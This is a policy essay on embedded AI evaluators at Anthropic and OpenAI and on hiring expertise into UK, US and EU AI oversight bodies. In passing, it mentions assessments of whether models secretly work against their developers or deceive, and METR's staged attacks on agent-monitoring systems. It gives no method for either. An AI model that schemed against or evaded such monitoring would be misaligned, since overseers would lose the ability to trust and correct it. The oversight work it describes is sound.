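Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, the obstacle was secrecy, because information that would help a competitor who has never visited Anthropic can be written down and used by outsiders. Most regulators, however, would be less prepared to use it than a competitor.

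The date on which most Anthropic employees could first use each model was one of the most useful facts METR learned, and one of the simplest. It let METR place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it did. An outsider might not think to ask for this date, and the company might not think to offer it, which Collins calls mismatched salience. METR has now removed that difficulty for everyone else by publishing the idea.

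The researchers' explanations of internal figures are harder to classify. Some probably just supplied information missing from a spreadsheet. Others may have relied on a sense of which measurements to trust, which the visitors could learn only by discussing many examples.

METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. They had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, so an outsider couldn't learn the answer from them even after years of working together. People can easily mistake this uncertainty for tacit knowledge, because an expert who says "it's hard to explain" may mean that the experts don't know.

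Because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That argument is serious, since a report meant to warn people about a race could speed it up, but the company that benefits from the secrecy also decides what to keep secret.

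METR reduced the problem by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. The terms may also improve. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which METR began two months before Anthropic announced the October arrangement. The October categories are narrower, though much of the evidence about how a company trains its models might still fall under "architecture" if Anthropic reads that word broadly.

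### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, describes the agreements as a pilot. The groups can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and partly trained models, depending on what each assessment needs.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable condition |
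|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | No published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
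| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public, with six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

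Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December for a pilot assessment at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. OpenAI vets the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The two plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

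Transluce cannot publish any results about the internal-only models, even though Apollo had argued for embedded evaluators largely because companies use powerful models before releasing them. Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety independently of OpenAI's managers but is not a regulator.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since the main readers of its findings are the OpenAI researchers who will use them to improve training. He still welcomes the work. It could be valuable for safety, and OpenAI's researchers may learn as much from Goodfire as it learns from them, but the public should not mistake it for an audit.

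### What evaluators may repeat

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information based on its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to (officially confirms) the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that her team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and the records were incomplete, Apollo could not publish what the engineer had said. It could tell readers only that OpenAI had refused its request for an attestation.

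There is a reasonable case for the rule. The engineer may be thinking of the wrong weekend, or may not know that another system was running in its place. A company will also find it harder to disavow a formal statement than an employee's remark. And Apollo can still use the remark to decide which records to search, even if it never publishes it.

The rule works best for facts that leave a record. If the engineer instead said that nobody on her team takes a certain safety test seriously, no log would show it, and the company would be unlikely to attest to it. Yet Apollo wanted to be inside a company to learn about just this sort of norm. Apollo's staff would remember the remark and might become more sceptical of the test, but they would have trouble passing their reasons on to anyone else.

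OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. She said employees are important because "they tell you what you're missing."

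Collins would agree with her. An evaluator with a list of approved contacts can ask about everything she already thinks is important, but the list may not include the person who knows about a problem she hasn't thought of. Casual messages between colleagues can also reveal such problems, because people write them without an inspector in mind. That advantage might not last if employees knew an inspector was reading.

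OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, added that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

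Mowshowitz accepts that the partners are credible and that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, but he thinks the pilots clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to something stronger. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

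### When staff are unsure what they may say

Employees may also hold back to protect themselves. A company that shares secrets with outsiders needs rules about how its staff do it, and a well-meaning researcher can break one. An employee who notices something odd has a strong reason not to mention it to an evaluator if she is unsure what the rules allow and thinks she could lose her job for breaking them.

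A list of approved contacts might help a little here, because an employee on it knows that she may talk. Anthropic's general encouragement to share covers more people but may leave them less sure what is safe to say. Either company could reduce this doubt by listing the subjects staff may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish honest mistakes. That would take almost no effort, though staff would probably wait to see how the company treated the first person who made a mistake before trusting the promise.

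### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) begins with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

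Gyges also criticises METR's size and funding. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Some of its funding came through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR.

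These ties are a problem, but they are hard to avoid in a field this small. If people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly from others who do it, skilled evaluators will tend to know one another, and many of them will work for the companies. An auditor with no such ties might be more independent but would probably take longer to notice that an internal score looked wrong. Requiring evaluators to disclose close relationships and step aside where they have one would deal with the worst cases without excluding every competent evaluator.

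Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without any one company's goodwill. But it can hardly do this kind of assessment without Anthropic's data, and inside the company it works on Anthropic's laptops.

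Gyges considers METR's lack of legal authority the least of these problems, but it may be the most serious. METR's staff work on site like resident bank examiners, but the comparison is misleading about their powers. The agencies that place examiners in banks can lower a bank's rating or issue an order, and the bank cannot remove the examiners. METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

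The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic announced METR's terms and METR published its November findings. Those findings count against the claim that METR is no check at all. METR said publicly that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, that a sentence in its public report could have been more informative, and that most of the best evidence was missing. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have kept quiet about all three. But none of the findings would have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model, and METR's account of the spring pilot shows that relationships affect what it decides to write. A harder test of its independence would come if it concluded that a company must delay a valuable product.

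A second embedded team could check METR's judgement in the meantime, as the other teams checked Singapore's score in the governments' joint exercise. Anthropic could give another group the data behind the 1.9 figure and ask for a separate estimate before either team saw the other's. The public still would not see the evidence, but would know whether two groups of experts had interpreted it the same way.

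### What reaches a regulator

Embedded evaluators talk to governments. METR says it partners with the UK's AI Security Institute, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, and belongs to a NIST consortium and a Californian task force on cybersecurity. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident in September. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also spoken to the Senate about misaligned AI.

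Outside evaluators can share some kinds of knowledge with officials more freely than others. METR presumably cannot share with the AI Office the figures that Anthropic redacted from a public report. But it can teach officials how to interpret such figures when they get them, why a poll of enthusiastic programmers is weak evidence, and how much a slow baseline can inflate a measured speed-up.

The EU Code entitles the AI Office to companies' safety reports without most redactions, and the Office has legal powers to demand more information. An official who had read METR's assessment could ask a company when most of its staff first got access to its newest model, and the company would find it harder to refuse her than to refuse METR. But she would get the answer as a document, without the weeks of conversation that helped METR's staff interpret what they saw.

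An official could learn more by joining an embedded team for a few months. The company might object to having a future inspector in its offices, and its engineers might speak less freely in front of someone whose employer can fine them.

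## Moving staff between AI companies and government

Governments rarely send officials into AI companies to learn how to test models, and more often hire people who learned it there. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and the EU opened its AI Office in 2024. By late 2026 the three bodies had very different teams.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
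|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | No clear public figure | Most of a safety unit of about 40 |
| Where senior staff came from | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Oxford, British intelligence | No permanent director | EU digital policy, Oxford |
| Turnover at the top | New directors in 2026 | Two directors gone in four months | Head of safety unit missing for 18 months |
| Pay | £105,000–145,000 for a team leader | Usually below $200,000 | About $55,000–120,000 |
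| Who does the testing | Mostly its own staff | Its own staff and some contractors | Its own staff, with contractors for each main risk |

The UK's AI Security Institute recruited directly from AI companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* reports that in less than three months the institute hired people with a combined total of more than 50 years of technical experience at frontier developers. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. The institute also recruited from the University of Oxford and from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

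By August 2025 the AI Security Institute had about 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Ian Hogarth, its chair, credits a structure that frees it from much of the civil service's bureaucracy. But its leadership has changed. Leung became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors, have replaced the interim director, who came from GCHQ.

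The American institute started in much the same way. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano as its first head of AI safety. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and had founded the organisation that METR grew out of. The government has since renamed the institute twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

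In April 2026, the US government's AI testing centre lost a new director within days of hiring him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has run the centre since then. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three more senior officials are to move to the White House because it wanted the centre's leaders closer to its decisions on AI.

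CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At $250,000 per employee, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to make the centre permanent by law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

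The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three and had the most trouble filling its top jobs. The post of head of AI safety was empty for about 18 months, until Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades' experience in digital policy, took it in December 2025 (Bertuzzi (2025), *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The search for a lead scientific adviser took even longer. The Commission found nobody suitable among its own staff or those of other EU institutions, so it opened the job to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. It eventually chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify that automated systems behave as intended (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

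Counts of the EU's evaluators vary a little. Stan gave 36 (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that its safety unit had over 40 people, mostly with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The AI Office announced 38 more staff in July (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026), but Uuk still put the safety unit at about 40 in October (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026, a Czech news item).

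### Competing for the same people

Technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, Transformer reports. The British institute advertised a job leading part of its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, at £105,000 to £145,000 (*Sub Team Lead*). The top of that range is about a fifth of $1 million. The best-paid jobs the AI Office advertised in 2025 offered about an eighth of $1 million, though EU staff pay very little tax. The main US federal pay scale has a maximum just under $200,000.

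Recruiters in Brussels face other obstacles besides money. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff normally have to be EU citizens, and recruiters are under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission preferred a European as scientific adviser, although its rules allow exceptions. Two years earlier, it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief competition economist, but she withdrew after a political backlash. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, which gives it far more candidates.

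The two bodies also recruit from each other. Friederike Grosse-Holz left the British institute for the AI Office, and at least two people moved from the AI Office to the institute in 2025.

Outside evaluators need the same people. METR recently raised commitments of roughly $2 million for each of its employees, so lack of funds probably isn't what limits its size, though it may want to stay small and the money may have to last for years. Meanwhile, its work has expanded. METR has placed staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI, staged attacks on both companies' systems for monitoring their AI agents, and investigated the hacking of Hugging Face.

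### Ways to move know-how

Hiring someone permanently moves the most know-how at once, since a new employee brings habits and hunches she could never have listed in a report. But confidentiality agreements usually bind her after she leaves the AI company. She can notice that a model's score looks too low, but she may not be free to explain the trick her old team used to fix the same problem. In Collins's terms, hiring is good at moving knowledge that people cannot easily put into words but poor at moving concealed knowledge. A regulator therefore also needs legal demands for documents, which are good at obtaining concealed knowledge but poor at capturing what people cannot easily put into words.

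Secondments are common elsewhere in government. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from Mila, a research institute in Montreal, von Knebel reports that the British civil service borrows finance specialists from private firms, Singapore sends officials to companies and takes company staff in return, and Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service. None of these arrangements places a frontier company's evaluators in one of the three bodies, and no other public scheme seems to. The law is one reason, since the main US programme for lending staff to federal agencies covers universities, nonprofits and local governments but not companies, and the EU's covers mainly national civil servants. Government evaluators don't seem to have a regular scheme for working inside companies either.

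Most existing fellowships teach policy. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical backgrounds in US federal agencies and congressional offices, and von Knebel wrote the Mila brief as a fellow of a similar programme. A fellow in a minister's office may learn how to commission an evaluation but is unlikely to learn how to debug one.

Governments and companies also learn from each other when they test a model together before its release. The British institute relies on this testing for regular conversations with the company staff who know a model best, and it has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint papers. But companies can stop taking part. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let the institute test their new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic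 could withhold new AI models*). If an institute never sees the newest models, what its many former company researchers know will gradually go out of date. CAISSI also relies on voluntary agreements (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*), while the AI Office can demand access by law.

Newcomers can also learn beside experienced evaluators, as young weapons designers did. The red-team job includes mentoring junior and senior researchers, and the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement promises colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. This is the closest thing government AI testing has to an apprenticeship. One person hired from a company can train several who have never worked at one, if she stays long enough and has time to teach.

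### Buying evaluations in

The AI Office makes up for its small team partly by hiring outside contractors. It issued a €9.08 million tender for help assessing models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six contracts each cover one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, leads the team for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Over three years, the team will write risk models, build tests and assess frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026).

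If all the contracts last three years, the tender costs about €3 million a year, enough to pay about 30 officials €100,000 each. The contractors already have the skills and could start sooner than new officials, but they take what they learn on the job with them when the contract ends. FAR.AI will hold its risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office, so officials can at least watch how specialists decide which threats matter. The Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts serving two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

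SecureBio, which belongs to FAR.AI's team, had already won a contract to build biological tests for the American centre (SecureBio, 2026), and it also works with Anthropic. Few organisations can do this work, so it makes sense for both governments to hire the same one, but both might then overlook the same threat. The AI Office also has to ask whether a contractor that depends on a company's goodwill for access will judge that company's models strictly.

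The American government has tried pooling its own experts instead. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a taskforce of experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They know a great deal about weapons, disease and codebreaking, and none of them has to leave a company to take part, but they still need someone who can tell whether the model was tested properly.

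### What the Mila brief proposes

Von Knebel points out that regulators need the companies' expertise but become easier to capture when they seek it. The brief describes three forms of capture. Money and the promise of jobs can sway officials. Officials can come to see company staff as colleagues whose good opinion matters. And a company can flood a regulator with technical material, or show it only the favourable part, until the regulator has no other information to rely on.

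Every method of learning from industry has a weakness, so von Knebel recommends using several. Besides secondments, the brief considers advisory councils, public consultations, joint research and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision and looser rules. Councils are cheap and quick to set up, but companies can dominate them. Only four of the 52 experts the EU assembled to write its AI ethics guidelines were ethicists, and the final text left out firm limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

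The brief makes six recommendations:

1. Pay technical staff competitively and fund independent research.
2. Use several ways of learning from industry, so that no single one dominates.
3. Make regulators wait at least two years before they work for a company they oversaw, and publish their meetings with companies.
4. Design secondments and sandboxes so that the regulator keeps the knowledge afterwards.
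5. Pay public-interest groups and academics to take part in consultations.
6. Assess both the learning and the risk of capture before and during each scheme.

The fourth is the most useful for AI testing, because an institute that learns nothing from an expert it borrows for a year will have to borrow another. But the brief doesn't explain how to tell whether the knowledge stayed. An institute could test how well its staff find planted faults, once before the expert arrives and again after she leaves. That would take a few days of work and would show more about what the staff learned than a report on their satisfaction with the visit.

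Von Knebel's recommendations to attract better government staff and to impose waiting periods also conflict, because waiting periods can put good candidates off, as von Knebel concedes. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 in government and could earn $1 million at a company. If she has to spend two years in another job at her old salary before joining the company, the wait costs her $1.6 million, or eight years of her government salary. A former bank examiner can work without waiting for a bank she never examined, but an AI evaluator may have tested every company that would want to hire her.

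### Shares, secrets and clearance

Company staff often own shares in their employer. If an evaluator holds $1 million in shares and her report lowers the company's value by 5%, she loses $50,000, which is close to the lowest salary the AI Office advertised. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. Selling the shares removes the conflict of interest, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. That should become easier, since Uuk's newsletter reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list on the stock market.

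A secondee has a deeper conflict of interest because she expects to go back. She might never slant a report, but everyone involved knows that her employer will decide her next promotion. The revolving-door studies suggest that people who make decisions alone about a future employer are the most likely to favour it. An institute could keep a secondee away from her own company's models, but she would then be testing its rivals' models.

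AI companies are unlikely to let a rival's employee examine their unreleased models, even on secondment to the government. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's report because it might help other developers. A secondee could still pass on much of her know-how without seeing a rival's secrets, by building software for running tests, teaching colleagues to read transcripts or testing models that anyone can download. Permanent hires raise the same worry to a lesser degree, since they may later return to industry.

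Security clearance often depends on nationality and is slow to get. A one-year secondment makes little sense if the clearance takes six months. Clearance matters most for tests that use secret information about weapons or attackers. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so people without clearance can presumably do much of the work.

Knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose a fraction a of what a secondee knows stops being useful with each major model release. After n releases,

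share still useful = (1 − a)ⁿ

At the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, there are six or seven releases in two years. If a tenth of a former evaluator's knowledge becomes outdated with each release, about half is left after two years, but if three-tenths does, only about a tenth is left. Her general skills should last much longer. Knowing that many empty answers suggest a broken test will still help with next year's model. A favourite prompt, however, may already be making results worse, as standard advice did for one model in the governments' joint exercise. This loss of current knowledge is reassuring for a company worried about its secrets, because a former evaluator has less to tell a rival after a year away.

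### Do the tests get better?

There is little evidence that hiring people from AI companies improves government evaluations. Neither Britain nor the EU seems to have published a comparison of its evaluations before and after such hiring, and nobody appears to have compared teams with and without these hires. The British institute has many former company researchers and has published some of the most careful work on testing methods. But it also had more money, faster hiring and early access to models, and any of these could explain its success. The institute paid about £64,000 for an outside review of its risk-assessment methods, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site. Repeating such a review as the staff changed could be a start on measuring the effect of these hires.

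It is unclear whether staff departures made the American centre's tests worse. ABC News reports that, after a year of departures, the centre stopped releasing its reports on how safely some AI systems performed, and that Congress began asking why in August. But officials can withhold good reports as well as bad ones, and the change may have had more to do with politics than with lost skill. Some work has also continued. NIST lists work on a Chinese model that came out in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, which is open for comment until February 2027. To learn whether the tests got worse, somebody would have to rerun the old ones with the new staff.

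Research on other regulators is not much more encouraging. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire the tougher regulators, but also evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to industry in their final year in office. These studies measure how strict officials were, not how well they understood what they were regulating. The claim that moving staff improves AI oversight rests mainly on the older cases from physics and weapons design, where people clearly learned from contact, and on the good sense of hiring someone who has done the job before.

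### Grow experts or hire them?

One argument for governments training their own experts is that career public servants have no divided loyalties, since they hold no shares in AI companies and have no former colleagues there. They also cost less to employ and may stay longer. Much of what an evaluator needs is ordinary skill in programming, statistics and careful reading, and the software is free. Universities and government laboratories already employ people who know biology or computer security better than most AI researchers do.

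Leung, who has worked on both sides, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that she loses sleep over how fast AI moves compared with the governments that must deal with it. If a regulator takes three years to train an evaluator from scratch, she will have learned on models that are no longer used. Some parts of training and deploying models are also visible only from inside a company. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that people who write rules for AI need to understand how companies do both.

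Britain's experience favours a mixed team, in which a few people from the companies set the standard and teach a larger number of newcomers. People from the companies are expensive and have conflicts of interest, but a government needs far fewer of them than if every evaluator had to come from a company. The arrangement works only while the team has current models to practise on. Britain has the teachers, but its access to those models depends on the companies' consent. The EU has a legal right to see the models but too few people to examine them.

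A regular exchange of staff between those two bodies would help both. A British evaluator who spent a year in Brussels would not be protecting a company that employed her or taking its rivals' secrets back to it. The two governments would still need to agree on what she could repeat in London, and nationality rules might be an obstacle. But people already move between the two bodies by resigning from one and joining the other, which is slower and leaves the first a person short.
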